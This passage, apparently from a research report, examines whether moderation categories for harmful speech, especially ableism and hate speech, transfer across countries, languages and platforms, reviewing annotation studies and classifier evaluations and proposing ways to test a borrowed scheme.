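Large differences in opposite directions had partly cancelled out. The correlation between the two countries' rankings was 0.554, so either ranking accounts for only about 31% of the variation in the other. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because only three to five people rated each comment, and two groups of Americans that small wouldn't have agreed perfectly either. Phutane and Vashistha don't report how well such groups agree, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement is due to differences between the countries.

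The explanations are better evidence of a cultural difference. Many Americans called the compliments controlling or passive-aggressive. Their objection is close to what disability activists call "inspiration porn", treating disabled people as inspiring simply because they are disabled. Indian raters rarely raised that idea. They paid more attention to what the sender meant and how the two people knew each other, and mostly took the compliments as sincere encouragement. One wrote, "honestly, sometimes I do want to be commended for being 'positive.'"

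The two groups differed in the opposite direction on the question about the partner. The Americans thought it was rude but not ableist, because someone could ask anybody the same thing. The Indian raters connected it with the fear that a partner is staying out of pity.

Disabled Indians strongly disliked pity, so they were not simply more tolerant of condescension. They found "Aww, I feel so bad for your children" deeply patronising. One suggested congratulating a disabled person on a new job without making assumptions. The invented coders drew much the same distinction between "gold star" and "well done". A category for pity might therefore need less rewriting for India than a category for praise.

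The study could not directly test for missing categories because the Indian participants rated comments that others had collected, but their explanations suggest a few possibilities. One participant thought that "If you were vegan, you wouldn't be disabled" was also about religion or caste. Women said that a question about whether someone's reproductive system worked added to the poor treatment they already received from doctors. Others said some questions might be tolerable in private but nobody should ask them on social media. Open coding of comments that disabled Indians have received might produce a category for exposing someone's disability in public.

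Phutane and Vashistha aren't consistent about whose reading is correct. They treat the Indian ratings as the ground truth when they score language models, but they also describe Indian participants as "overlooking the infantilizing or dismissive tone" of the superhero comment, which makes the American reading the standard. One could defend that standard with Cercas Curry and colleagues' argument that a remark can rely on a demeaning stereotype whether or not the recipient minds. However, they tied that argument to a particular culture's stereotypes, so one would first have to show that Indians who send this compliment draw on the same idea as Americans who send it.

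### Telling a model which country it is in

A platform could try to correct a shifted boundary by telling its classifier where a comment comes from. Phutane and Vashistha tested this with eight language models, four American and four Indian, all now outdated. Without any mention of India, the American models gave the ableist comments mean ableism scores between 7.61 and 9.32, all above the Indian raters' mean of 6.97. Claude and GPT-4 called the charity comment "inspiration porn". The Indian models' means ranged from 4.01 to 7.04. Two of these models, Nanda and Gajendra, almost exactly matched the Indian raters' mean, though matching means can hide disagreements about individual comments.

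Adding India to the prompt made no significant difference to seven of the models. Nanda's mean score fell from 7.04 to 6.71, and its score for "Have you tried advil or tylenol?" fell from 5.67 to 3.67. A general drop in scores is the wrong correction, because Indian raters scored compliments lower than Americans did but scored the question about the partner much higher. The model would need instructions about which comments to treat differently.

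The language of the comment affected the models' scores more than the name of the country did. The researchers translated all 100 comments into casual and formal Hindi. Indian participants' ratings did not change significantly between English and Hindi, but GPT-4's and Gemini's ableism scores fell in both versions, and Claude's and Llama's fell in the formal one. GPT-4 scored "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" at 7.67 in English and 2.67 in formal Hindi. Nanda's scores did not change significantly, although the study's abstract describes all eight models as more tolerant in Hindi. With most of these models, a platform would have given Hindi speakers less protection under the same category.

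Hindi also has casual and formal words for "you", which hint at the relationship between sender and recipient. Indian participants read "Why don't you get better glasses?" as a friend's question in casual Hindi and as a stranger's intrusion in formal Hindi. Across all the comments, they rated the casual versions as slightly less toxic, but the evidence is weak, since the reported Z of 1.86 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the "p<0.001" in the text. Llama, Claude and Krutrim gave the casual versions higher toxicity scores, while Gemini and Airavata gave them lower ones. English has only one "you", so a codebook translated from English would probably have no rule about casual and formal forms.

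### Extreme speech in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya

Instead of exporting a finished scheme, a team can write one for several countries from the start. Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022), in *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, did this for XTREMESPEECH, a dataset of 20,297 passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. Thirteen local fact-checkers collected the passages in 2020 and 2021 from the social media and messaging groups they followed, and labelled them. "Extreme speech" is a term from anthropology for speech that pushes the boundaries of civility. The scheme had three main labels:

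| Label | Meaning | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Uncivil speech about a group or an institution of power | Moderate, but usually leave up |
| Exclusionary | Speech that calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group | Remove |
| Dangerous | Speech with a reasonable chance of triggering harm to a vulnerable group | Remove |

The fact-checkers helped design the scheme, but these definitions build on earlier work by Susan Benesch, who studies speech that can lead to violence, and the anthropologist Sahana Udupa, who co-wrote the paper. The three labels are therefore only partly emic. The definition of "dangerous" in particular reads like theory, since a passage has to meet five conditions, including an influential speaker and an audience with fears that the speaker can exploit.

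To check the labels, fact-checkers relabelled about 2,500 of their colleagues' passages in each country. Kappa was only 0.23 overall, ranging from 0.08 in Brazil to 0.35 in Germany. The second annotator agreed with 78% of the derogatory labels, 40% of the exclusionary ones and 19% of the dangerous ones. The second annotator saw only the text, and so could hardly judge how influential the speaker was. The dataset also contains no harmless passages, so the annotators had only the harder distinctions to make. Agreement about whom a passage targeted was much higher, at 0.69.

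The most clearly emic category came out of a dispute about targets in Kenya. The Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, who make up about 17% and 13% of the population, were both in power at the time. One fact-checker labelled them ethnic minorities, because people often set them against everyone else. The other objected that they were among the largest groups and well represented in positions of power, and had labelled them indigenous groups. After several discussions, they agreed on a new target label, "large ethnic groups", and relabelled the passages it might affect. It became the most common target in Kenya:

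| Target | Brazil | Germany | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,479 | 367 | 418 | 396 |
| Immigrants | 28 | 2,355 | 109 | 292 |
| Religious minorities | 16 | 1,269 | 3,522 | 111 |
| Historically oppressed castes | 45 | 1 | 853 | 33 |
| Large ethnic groups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,273 |
| Any other | 1,066 | 34 | 356 | 1,534 |

A list that protected only minorities would have had no suitable place for those 2,273 messages, which are 45% of the Kenyan total. The zeros elsewhere are harder to interpret, because the other teams may have had no use for the label or may have done most of their work before it existed. At least one of those teams could see it, since the published picture of the annotation form, set to India, includes it. But the label came from a discussion of passages that people had already labelled, and Maronikolakis and colleagues don't say when the other teams first saw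 it.

The last row suggests the list was still incomplete. Around 30% of the targets in both Brazil and Kenya were "any other", so a second round of coding there might well have produced more local categories.

### Training a classifier in one country and using it in another

Maronikolakis and colleagues also trained a multilingual model, mBERT, on each country's passages and tested it on all four countries. They scored it separately on derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech.

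The paper calls these scores F1, but they behave like recall. About 65% of the Kenyan passages are derogatory, so a classifier that called all of them derogatory would have a precision of 0.65, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 0.79. In the paper, always guessing "derogatory" scores 100. The model trained in Brazil scored 100 on derogatory speech from each of the other countries only because it called everything from them derogatory.

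Averaging a model's three scores gives a fairer picture, since a model that always gives the same answer averages 33.3:

| Trained on | Average in Brazil | Average in Germany | Average in India | Average in Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 49.4 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Germany | 31.4 | 42.9 | 36.9 | 37.3 |
| India | 35.5 | 32.1 | 62.6 | 39.2 |
| Kenya | 35.8 | 30.0 | 42.4 | 60.2 |

Every model scored highest in the country its training data came from, and only the Kenyan model averaged more than 40 in any other country. The Indian model's score dropped most on dangerous speech, from 81.3 in India to 6.3 in Kenya.

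Culture is only one possible reason for the drop, because the countries' datasets also differed in many other ways. The Brazilian passages were in Portuguese and came from WhatsApp groups, while the German ones came from five other platforms. Derogatory speech made up 93% of the Brazilian data and 44% of the Indian data. The German annotators labelled only 16 passages dangerous, compared with 1,361 in India. Each country had only two to four annotators, and those in Brazil barely agreed with each other, so a model trained on their labels may have learned two or three people's habits.

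India and Kenya both had enough English passages to test transfer without a difference in language. A model trained on Kenyan English averaged 71.5 on other Kenyan passages and 34.6 on Indian ones. On a second set of held-out passages, it averaged 67.2 and 35.4. A shared language therefore wasn't enough for the Kenyan model to transfer well to Indian passages. The model trained on Indian English averaged 34.9 on Indian passages in one set and 59.7 in the other, which is too unstable to interpret.

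The words that mBERT relied on may explain why. For Kenya they included "luo" and "kikuyu", and for India "Muslims" and "Rohingyas". A model that has learned to associate harm with the names of Kenyan ethnic groups has few useful cues in the Indian passages, most of which target religious minorities. This is a failure of the classifier. The category might still be sound, because someone who understands "speech that calls for the exclusion of a vulnerable group" can apply it to a group they have only just heard of.

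A language model that reads the definition might be able to do the same. Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS*, tested this on different material, 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Annotators in all three countries used one codebook to decide whether a comment referred to gender and, if so, whether it did so negatively, positively or neutrally. The researchers compared SetFit, a small classifier trained on labelled comments, with gpt-5.4, which received only the definitions. The scores are macro F1:

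| Classifier | Does the comment refer to gender? | Negative, positive or neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| SetFit, trained on the same country | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| SetFit, trained on the other two countries | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| gpt-5.4, given the definitions | 0.84 | 0.64 |

SetFit did much worse on the second question without local training data, even though it had more examples to learn from. Given the written definitions and no labelled comments, gpt-5.4 got most of the way to the locally trained classifier's performance. On comments drawn at random, which are closer to what a platform would see, gpt-5.4's score on the second question dropped to 0.53, while a SetFit model trained on all three countries scored 0.64, so local labels were still worth having. But a team that moves its categories to a new country today can probably avoid a good part of the failure that Maronikolakis and colleagues found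 if it gives a model the definitions instead of another country's labels.

The language gap also appeared in a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, which scored 0.62 on the second question for English comments, 0.51 for comments in local languages and 0.55 for comments that mixed languages.

### Moving WinoQueer to the Philippines

WinoQueer, the bias benchmark built from a survey of mostly American LGBTQ+ people, gives a rough count of how much of an insider list survives a move. Gamboa and Lee (2024), in *Filipino Benchmarks for Measuring Sexist and Homophobic Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, adapted its 182 stereotypes for the Philippines and recorded the problems they met:

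| Problem | Stereotypes affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The English phrase has no direct equivalent | 41 | "Social justice warriors" became people who fight for too many causes |
| The stereotype is meaningless in the Philippines | 33 | "Asexual people haven't tried hard enough" |

They reworded the stereotypes in the first row and dropped those in the second. Some stereotypes had both problems, and others had more than one translation. "Promiscuous", for example, became both a literal phrase and a Filipino figure of speech about being itchy. The counts therefore don't add up exactly to the 140 stereotypes in the finished list.

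The identity terms changed more than the stereotypes. WinoQueer has nine terms for queer people, and the Filipino version has four. *Bakla* and *bading* refer to people regarded as male who identify or present as feminine. English speakers might call some of them gay men and others trans women. *Tomboy* and *lesbiyana* cover a similar range for people regarded as female. An American scheme that separates abuse of gay men from abuse of trans women would divide a group that many Filipinos describe with one word.

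Gamboa, who speaks Filipino, did most of the adaptation himself, without a new survey of queer Filipinos. He and Lee relied partly on a 1996 study for the view that bisexuality and asexuality are foreign ideas in the Philippines. Filipinos who now use the English words "bisexual" or "asexual" for themselves may receive the abuse that the new list leaves out.

The adaptation also added no stereotypes specific to the Philippines, as Gamboa and Lee acknowledge. Checking an American list for items that don't fit can only remove items. A derived etic would require comparing the American list with an independently made Filipino one.

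A later benchmark suggests how much such a check can miss. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) adapts BBQ, a set of question templates that American researchers wrote to test models for bias. The Filipino version has 123 templates, of which 53 are translations, 18 are modified and 52 are new. The new ones draw on work by Filipino gender scholars and on newspaper and magazine columns. One tests for the stereotype that tomboys are good with cars. The team removed templates about trans people in sport because that dispute isn't prominent in the Philippines.

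The 52 new templates show that translation alone would have left out a lot of documented material, but Gamboa and colleagues chose how many to write, so the number doesn't measure how much the American list lacked. Both the original BBQ, which researchers wrote, and WinoQueer, whose stereotypes came from queer people, needed substantial changes for the Philippines.

### Do outsider categories travel better?

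*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) gave annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States a United Nations definition of hate speech and asked them whether 1,580 English posts were hateful. Five people in each country labelled every post, and the majority answer became that country's label. The definition is general and was written for international use, so one might expect it to transfer better than a category based on disabled Americans' reactions to compliments.

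All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries averaged 78.8%, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. Lee and colleagues also compared randomly formed groups of annotators, which the study of disabled raters did not do. They repeatedly drew two groups of five, ignoring nationality, and these groups agreed on about 81% of posts. Nationality therefore accounted for only about two percentage points of disagreement on average. For Singapore and South Africa it accounted for about seven, far more than chance would produce.

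On average, the definition therefore worked only slightly worse in other populations than in the original ones. It didn't work especially well in the original populations, where Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States.

It also worked less well on local material. The researchers took 980 posts from an existing dataset that mostly reflects North America and collected 600 more in the other four countries, using search terms that people there had suggested. Average agreement between countries was 80.5% on the existing posts and 76.2% on the local ones. Annotators in Australia, Britain and South Africa marked a post with a slur for Aboriginal Australians as hateful, while those in Singapore and the United States did not, possibly because they did not know the word. When two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts, they most often attributed the disagreement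 to sarcasm.

Naming the country in the prompt didn't help GPT-4 here either. Its answers matched the American labels for 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean labels for 74.7%. When the researchers asked it whether posts were hateful in Singapore, the match with the Singaporean labels was 73.3%.

More detailed instructions make annotators more consistent, but agreement can still vary between countries and languages when annotators share a codebook. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, using one codebook based on Twitter's own policy. In the samples from four countries where English dominated Twitter, agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.64 for the United States, 0.63 for India, 0.53 for Nigeria and 0.51 for Kenya. Across eight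 languages, it ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

Indian annotators applied an American company's policy about as consistently as American annotators did. But agreement was measured only within each group, and each group labelled only its own country's tweets, so the two groups could each be consistent and still differ on what counts as hateful. The first author also reviewed every tweet that anyone had marked as hateful, so the final labels partly reflect one person's reading of the policy.

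Consistent annotators can also miss the same things. Tonneau and colleagues' definition of hate lists attacks based on race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation. It does not list disability or caste, and caste accounted for 16% of the Indian targets in XTREMESPEECH. If annotators followed the list literally, they would have labelled a caste slur "offensive" at most, and the high kappa for India would not reveal the problem.

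Koch and colleagues' codebook requires annotators to give a comment's effect more weight than the sender's intention and to count benevolent sexism as negative. Indian annotators followed these rules very consistently, with an alpha of 0.83 on whether comments about gender were negative, positive or neutral. The disabled Indians in Phutane and Vashistha's study, however, often judged comments by the sender's intention. The two groups were judging different kinds of comments, but the contrast is a reminder that annotators can agree on how to apply a rule without being asked whether they would have chosen it.

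In Nigeria, alpha on the same question was only 0.49. The annotators there reached no majority on 19% of the comments about gender, compared with 1% in India and 3% in Kenya. Some of them read phrases such as "big boy" and "man must hustle" as plain description, while others read them as praise or a stereotype. The codebook may define this boundary badly for Nigeria. But another of the disputed phrases, *nwanyi oma* ("good woman"), is Igbo, and the three Nigerian annotators reported knowing English, Hausa and Yoruba. Some of the disagreement may have come from hiring too few people to cover the country's languages.

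These studies don't show that outsider categories transfer better than insider ones. Outsider codebooks can produce fairly consistent labels in many countries, but the insider schemes were never tested that way. Both kinds of scheme worked best on direct attacks that take little local knowledge to recognise. For example, the comment that disabled people are defective got nearly the same rating in India as in the United States. Categories that depend on knowing a slur, recognising sarcasm or judging the motive behind a compliment transferred poorly, whether insiders or outsiders wrote them.

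### Telling the three failures apart

The failures in these studies fall into the three groups as follows:

| Failure | In insider or partly insider schemes | In outsider schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Absent category | XTREMESPEECH had no label for Kenya's large ethnic groups until its annotators added one; WinoQueer's stereotypes about asexual people had no agreed Filipino counterpart | Tonneau and colleagues' definition does not list caste |
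| Shifted boundary | Disabled Americans called compliments ableist that disabled Indians called encouraging | Nigerian annotators could not agree whether "man must hustle" was description or stereotype |
| Different severity | No clear case, because ratings of ableism mix severity with boundaries | People in different countries ranked the same kinds of content differently |

*Understanding International Perceptions of the Severity of Harmful Content Online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries about how severe they considered various kinds of harmful content. In every country, perceived severity rose roughly exponentially towards the worst content, but people in different countries disagreed about which kinds were worse. A single worldwide order of priority for moderators would therefore suit some countries better than others, even if they all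 accepted the same categories.

A single rating often can't show whether groups disagree about how severe a comment is or about whether it belongs in the category. The Indian raters' 1.63 for "It's amazing how positive you are!" could mean that they didn't consider the comment ableist, or that they did but thought it did little harm. Their explanations favour the first reading, since they described such comments as kind. Without the explanations, a platform might have kept the comment in the category and reduced the penalty, and people would still have seen their friends' compliments carry a label they thought was wrong.

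An apparent shift in a category's boundary can also be a sign that a category is missing. The Indian raters gave "Are you sure your partner loves you?" a high score for ableism, and their explanations were about the fear of being a burden and of being loved out of pity. A team could widen an existing category to include the comment, but the harm they described may be a separate one with its own examples. The team would have to collect comments from disabled Indians to find out.

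## Do the categories transfer to other platforms?

XTREMESPEECH can't isolate the effect of changing countries, because the platforms changed too. A cleaner test would change the platform but keep the same community. Suppose the three invented coders built their categories from public comments, and a company now wants to use those categories in private group chats and in a game with voice chat.

In a public thread, a classifier can read the post that a comment answers, but in the game, a blind man may have mentioned his bus trip the evening before, with no record of it. "Good for you!" may be bearable in a chat among five friends but humiliating in front of 50,000 strangers. A long post gives a classifier more context than a three-word message, but it can also make the relevant remark harder to find. Rules also differ between platforms, and a dating site invites personal questions that a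 professional network might forbid. Users also develop their own slang, which changes over time.

These differences can leave a category absent, shift its boundary or change how severe people find it, as a move to another country can.

### Disabled people in social virtual reality

In social virtual reality (VR), people wear headsets and meet as avatars, the digital bodies they control. In *Beyond Harassment*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 67 disabled adults in the United States about harassment in social VR. They first drew up a list of eight types of harassment from 32 earlier papers on VR, social media and offline life. Participants ticked the types they had experienced or added new ones, described each incident, and rated any resulting harm on a five-point scale.

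They reported 152 incidents. The last column here is an estimate of what a classifier could find in a transcript of the conversation:

| Type of incident | Number | Would a transcript show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Insults and mockery about disability | 43 | Usually |
| Social exclusion | 28 | Rarely, if people simply ignore someone |
| Physical harassment by avatars | 16 | No |
| Invasive personal questions | 14 | Yes |
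| Treating disability as inability | 13 | Often |
| Mimicking a disability | 12 | Only if the person imitates speech |
| Accusations of faking a disability | 11 | Yes |
| Sexual harassment | 11 | Only the spoken part |
| Deliberately triggering symptoms | 3 | Rarely |
| Overhearing abuse of other disabled people | 1 | Yes, but not who overheard it |

The invented category of disbelief would carry over easily, since it covers accusations of faking. Patronising praise doesn't appear, but the survey asked about harassment, and few people would call a compliment harassment. Participants also saw a list that included the first eight types, so the reappearance of those types in VR is weaker evidence than if people had named them unprompted.

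The last two types were new. One man had told others about his extreme fear of people who pick their noses, and somebody picked their nose and laughed. A text-based scheme has no category for this, and even a person watching would need to know what he had said.

Li and colleagues distinguish harassment (the behaviour) from harm (its effect on the recipient). They coded the answers into 19 types of harm in five groups: emotional, internalised (such as lost self-worth), social, "somatic recall" (the return of symptoms or trauma) and "sensational". The last group includes phantom sensations, in which someone in VR feels something with no physical cause. Three participants reported phantom sensations, which had a mean severity of 4.00, the second highest of the 19 types. One woman said that while a group mocked her eyesight, she felt as if someone had plucked out her eyes. Another felt a seizure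 coming on when a user subjected her to intense flashes.

Scheuerman and colleagues' four types of harm came from content on ordinary platforms and have no obvious place for a sensation without an injury. But there are only three reports, and the two examples may not belong together. The first woman may have been describing how much the mockery hurt. The second case may have been a physical danger rather than a phantom sensation, since flashing lights can cause seizures in some people.

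A classifier couldn't use a phantom sensation as a label, because the sensation happens in the recipient's body. It can still point to behaviour that needs a category, such as aiming flashing lights at someone who has disclosed a neurological condition. A platform would have to monitor the lights to detect this behaviour.

The researchers did the coding, so the participants were informants in the sense used earlier. The method was thematic analysis, which looks for patterns in data without following grounded theory's full procedure. Everyone in the sample had experienced harassment in VR, so the study doesn't show how common such harassment is. It also didn't test a classifier, which leaves open how well a scheme built from posts would work on the speech a classifier can read.

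### Insults to programming languages

Software forums use ordinary text but have unusual norms. Moderators on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, deleted comments such as "SO isn't a code writing service. You should do your homework yourself" as unfriendly. In *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue*, Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2026) sampled 1,000 of the site's deleted comments and extended an earlier taxonomy of offensive language from eight attributes to 14. The first author identified the attributes and the second checked them, without involving the people who had received the comments.

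The taxonomy classifies comments by whom or what they attack. "Python sucks!!!" is "entity abuse", and "You are right, stupid me" is "self-abuse". A scheme built with an affected community would probably have neither category, because the first comment attacks a programming language and the second insults only its writer. The categories make more sense for a forum where the concern is driving newcomers away, since hostility may put off beginners even when it isn't directed at anyone.

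Cheriyan and colleagues then tried their Stack Overflow classifiers on about 500 comments from each of three other places where programmers talk. The classifier for rude or offensive comments had an F1 of 0.92 at home. Elsewhere, everything it flagged was offensive, but it missed most of what it should have found:

| Platform | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
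| Slack | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Gitter | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The classifier for merely unfriendly comments instead produced mostly false positives on the new platforms, where only about a quarter of the comments it flagged were unfriendly. What counts as explicit abuse seems to be much the same across these sites, even when a classifier for it misses local forms, but what counts as unfriendly may depend more on each site's standards of behaviour.

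The researchers call this a pilot, and more than the platform changed. On Stack Overflow, moderators had decided which comments were offensive, while the other comments came from the researchers' earlier datasets. GitHub comments also tend to be long, and the system had a 250-character limit.

### A new platform or a new definition?

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. Of these, 41 had their own definitions, 71 borrowed one and 23 reported none. A researcher who trains a classifier on one dataset and tests it on another will therefore often change the definition without meaning to. Seventy of the datasets drew on Twitter and only ten on Reddit, so what researchers know about online hate is largely about Twitter.

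An early study, *A Web of Hate* (Saleem, Dillon and colleagues, 2017), did keep the definition fixed. The researchers trained simple classifiers on Reddit communities devoted to attacking Black people, fat people or women, counting every comment there as hateful instead of using annotators. They then tested the classifiers on similar communities on Voat, a site much like Reddit, and on separate web forums.

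In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on OLID, a collection of English tweets, and tested it on the English part of MLMA, another collection of tweets. The platform and language stayed the same, but OLID labels tweets as offensive or not, while MLMA labels them as hateful, abusive, disrespectful, fearful and so on. The researchers counted every MLMA tweet as offensive unless its only label was "normal".

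In a third study, *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*, Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on COLD, a dataset from the Chinese platforms Weibo and Zhihu. They tested it on 500 newly labelled comments from each of four platforms, including those two.

| Move | What changed | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saleem and colleagues, Reddit to Voat | Platform | 0.77–0.79 | 0.73–0.80 |
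| Saleem and colleagues, Reddit to web forums | Platform | 0.79 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Saleem and colleagues, one target group to another | Target | 0.77–0.79 | 0.32–0.51 |
| Ren and colleagues, English tweets | Definition and way of collecting | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Ren and colleagues, Chinese, to Weibo | Annotators, and probably time and topic | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Ren and colleagues, Chinese, to Xiaohongshu | The same, plus the platform | 0.79 | 0.22 |

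(The English scores are macro F1, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.)

The first two rows show that changing platforms can cause little loss in performance. These were favourable cases because the Voat communities had the same names as the Reddit ones and similar users, and all the sites allowed long posts in threads. Saleem and colleagues warned that Twitter and Facebook would probably need more work.

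Their definition also came from the attackers rather than the targets. It counts a hate group's small talk as hateful, including one member's complaint about how easily people get around bans. It would never capture patronising praise, since people don't form communities to send it. The test used the same definition as the training, so a high score means the classifier recognised how these groups talk, not that it found what hurts the people they talk about.

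The English macro F1 of 0.43 is lower than the 0.47 a classifier would have scored by calling every tweet offensive, since only 11.8% of the MLMA test tweets were normal. This doesn't mean the model had lost the ability to recognise abuse. MLMA's creators searched for tweets with words about identity, and its labels count milder content as offensive than OLID's do, so a model that applies OLID's narrower definition will score poorly on MLMA.

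A mismatch between labels can even produce a score of zero. Fillies and Paschke (2025), in *Improving Hate Speech Classification with Cross-Taxonomy Dataset Integration*, trained a classifier on one hate speech dataset and tested it on another that had a single "LGBT+" label. On the 465 comments with that label, its F1 score was 0.00. But it appears to have detected about 82% of them and labeled them as attacks on gay people, because its training data had separate labels for gay and trans people.

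In the Chinese study, the Weibo result is the most surprising because the classifier had trained on Weibo comments. Comments from the same site at another time, with other topics and annotators, were nearly as hard to classify as those from a new site. Xiaohongshu was harder still, partly because 144 of its 168 offensive comments were implicit, relying on sarcasm or innuendo, compared with about half of those on Weibo. The classifier missed 144 of the 168. A category can therefore be sound on both platforms and still be much harder to detect on one of them.

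Current safety classifiers also perform differently across datasets. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 85.3% on hate speech written by language models and 55.5% on a dataset from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The second dataset scores hatefulness on a continuous scale, so the 55.5% depends partly on the cut-off chosen for "hateful".

A narrow category can transfer better. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) trained classifiers on one of two datasets and tested them on the other, where they performed only slightly worse than on the dataset they were trained on. The datasets came from different platforms, and their coding schemes differed but captured similar ideas of violence. That similarity probably helped more than the subject of violence itself, given how easily outsiders misread talk of violence in Chicago.

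None of these studies asked members of an affected community to apply categories the community had built on one platform to content from another. The evidence suggests that such categories would have a good chance of working on a similar platform if their definitions stayed the same, but that evidence comes from categories that affected communities did not build.

### Coded language and time

A single platform's users and rules also change over time. Wang and colleagues point out that Meta and X have changed their policies on transphobic hate speech. A classifier trained on moderators' decisions from before such a change would enforce the old policy.

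Words change faster than policies, partly because users replace a coded term once moderators recognise it. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, therefore classified coded language by how people hide its meaning, rather than by listing terms. They gave their taxonomy to three language models and tested them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. GPT-5.4 had a macro F1 of 0.84 with this taxonomy, 0.77 with no taxonomy, and 0.75 with two older taxonomies that covered fewer ways of hiding meaning.

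The lesson may apply to policy-conditioned classifiers, because a model given an incomplete list may treat it as complete. But the study tested whether models could detect hidden meanings, not whether those meanings were harmful. Members of the affected community also use coded language, as Chance and Chang's example of the asterisk on Black Twitter shows. A scheme that treated disguised spelling as a sign of abuse would punish people for trying to avoid a faulty filter.

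A harm category should describe what a remark does, and a separate glossary should list current slang. The category "disbelief" can then stay the same while the words for accusing someone of faking a disability change every few months.

### Conversations with AI models

Developers also use categories from social media to screen users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. For example, *Optimus* (2025) tests Perspective, which Google trained on online forums, as a toxicity filter for conversational AI. In these conversations, a model writes the answers, and the person a remark is about may not be present.

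Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, ran two classifiers on conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots:

| Classifier | Users' messages flagged | Models' answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 2.9% | 3.2% |

Users were more than twice as toxic as the models by the first measure, but slightly less toxic by the second. The researchers set a low threshold for Detoxify and ran it only on languages it supports, so the categories alone don't explain the difference between the measures. Nobody labelled the messages by hand, so it isn't clear which tool was more accurate.

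The invented category of patronising praise, which depends on who receives the praise and how they presented the activity, shows where a definition can fail. Take the sentence "You took the bus by yourself? Good for you!" and put it in four conversations:

| Where the sentence appears | Who is speaking? | Who receives it? | Does the definition fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's answer to a blind user who mentioned a bus trip while asking about timetables | A model | The user | Yes, if praise needs no admirer behind it |
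| A draft that a user asked for, to send to a blind colleague | The user, if he sends it | The colleague, who is absent | Not yet, and the colleague's own words are missing |
| A blind user's question about why a stranger's remark annoyed her | The stranger, whom she is quoting | Nobody in this conversation | No |
| A scene in a novel that a user is writing | A character | Another character | No |

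The first case requires only that praise be defined by its wording rather than by what the speaker feels. The coders had decided to include well-meant praise, so they don't need to know what the speaker intended. The classifier often has access to the whole conversation, which makes it easier to check whether the user presented the trip as an achievement.

Other definitions would need more work. Saleem and colleagues define hateful speech as speech that expresses the speaker's own hatred, and a chatbot probably doesn't hate anyone. About 36% of the definitions in Wang and colleagues' review refer to intent. Read literally, these definitions would exclude a model's answer however badly it demeaned the reader.

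In the second case, the harm depends on something that hasn't happened. A chatbot could warn the user that his colleague might find the message patronising, but a social media filter usually can't do that until someone has written the message. The third case is the most worrying for the affected community, because a classifier that reacts to the sentence alone would flag a disabled person for asking for help with that sentence, much as small models flagged autistic people's discussions with one another in the AUTALIC tests.

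Some insults target a machine. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of toxic posts about AI, has a separate label for attacks on AI systems. Its detector's labels and the human labels both marked 88 posts as toxic but differed on the target in 30 of them. In eight of these, the detector had confused AI systems, the companies that make them and the people who like them. The posts came from social media, but someone who swears at a chatbot raises the same question as the programmer who insulted Python. A general toxicity score may well be high even though no person was insulted.

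AILuminate avoids some of these problems because it was written for chatbots' answers. None of the studies described here takes categories that affected communities built from posts and tests them on conversations with AI models, so the table above is based on reasoning from a definition rather than on test results.

New coding might also identify harms that don't occur in posts. For example, a chatbot could give blind users simpler recipes than it gives everyone else, without using any patronising words. No individual user would notice, because each sees only their own answers, and a classifier that judges one answer at a time would miss it too. To name this harm, disabled people would have to compare answers to the same question with and without a mention of disability.

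## Testing for transfer and repairing a scheme that fails

A team can find most of these failures before it launches a classifier, using a few hundred posts and perhaps twenty people from the new group, such as disabled people in another country or on another platform. The source group is the people whose readings produced the scheme. The order of the tests matters because a team that starts by measuring the classifier's accuracy may get a low number and not know whether the categories or the model caused it.

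### Coverage

The team asks members of the new group for posts they found harmful, ideally ones they received themselves. For each post, a member writes a sentence about what is wrong with it and only then looks for a category in the borrowed scheme, with "none of these" as an option. People who want to be helpful will stretch a category to fit, and the sentence helps the team notice this. If somebody writes "he told everyone about my illness" and then picks "disbelief", the scheme has no category that fits the post well.

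Suppose members bring 100 posts and find a suitable category for 70. The other 30 go to open coding. If 12 of those 30 are about someone exposing a disability in public, the scheme probably lacks a category for that harm.

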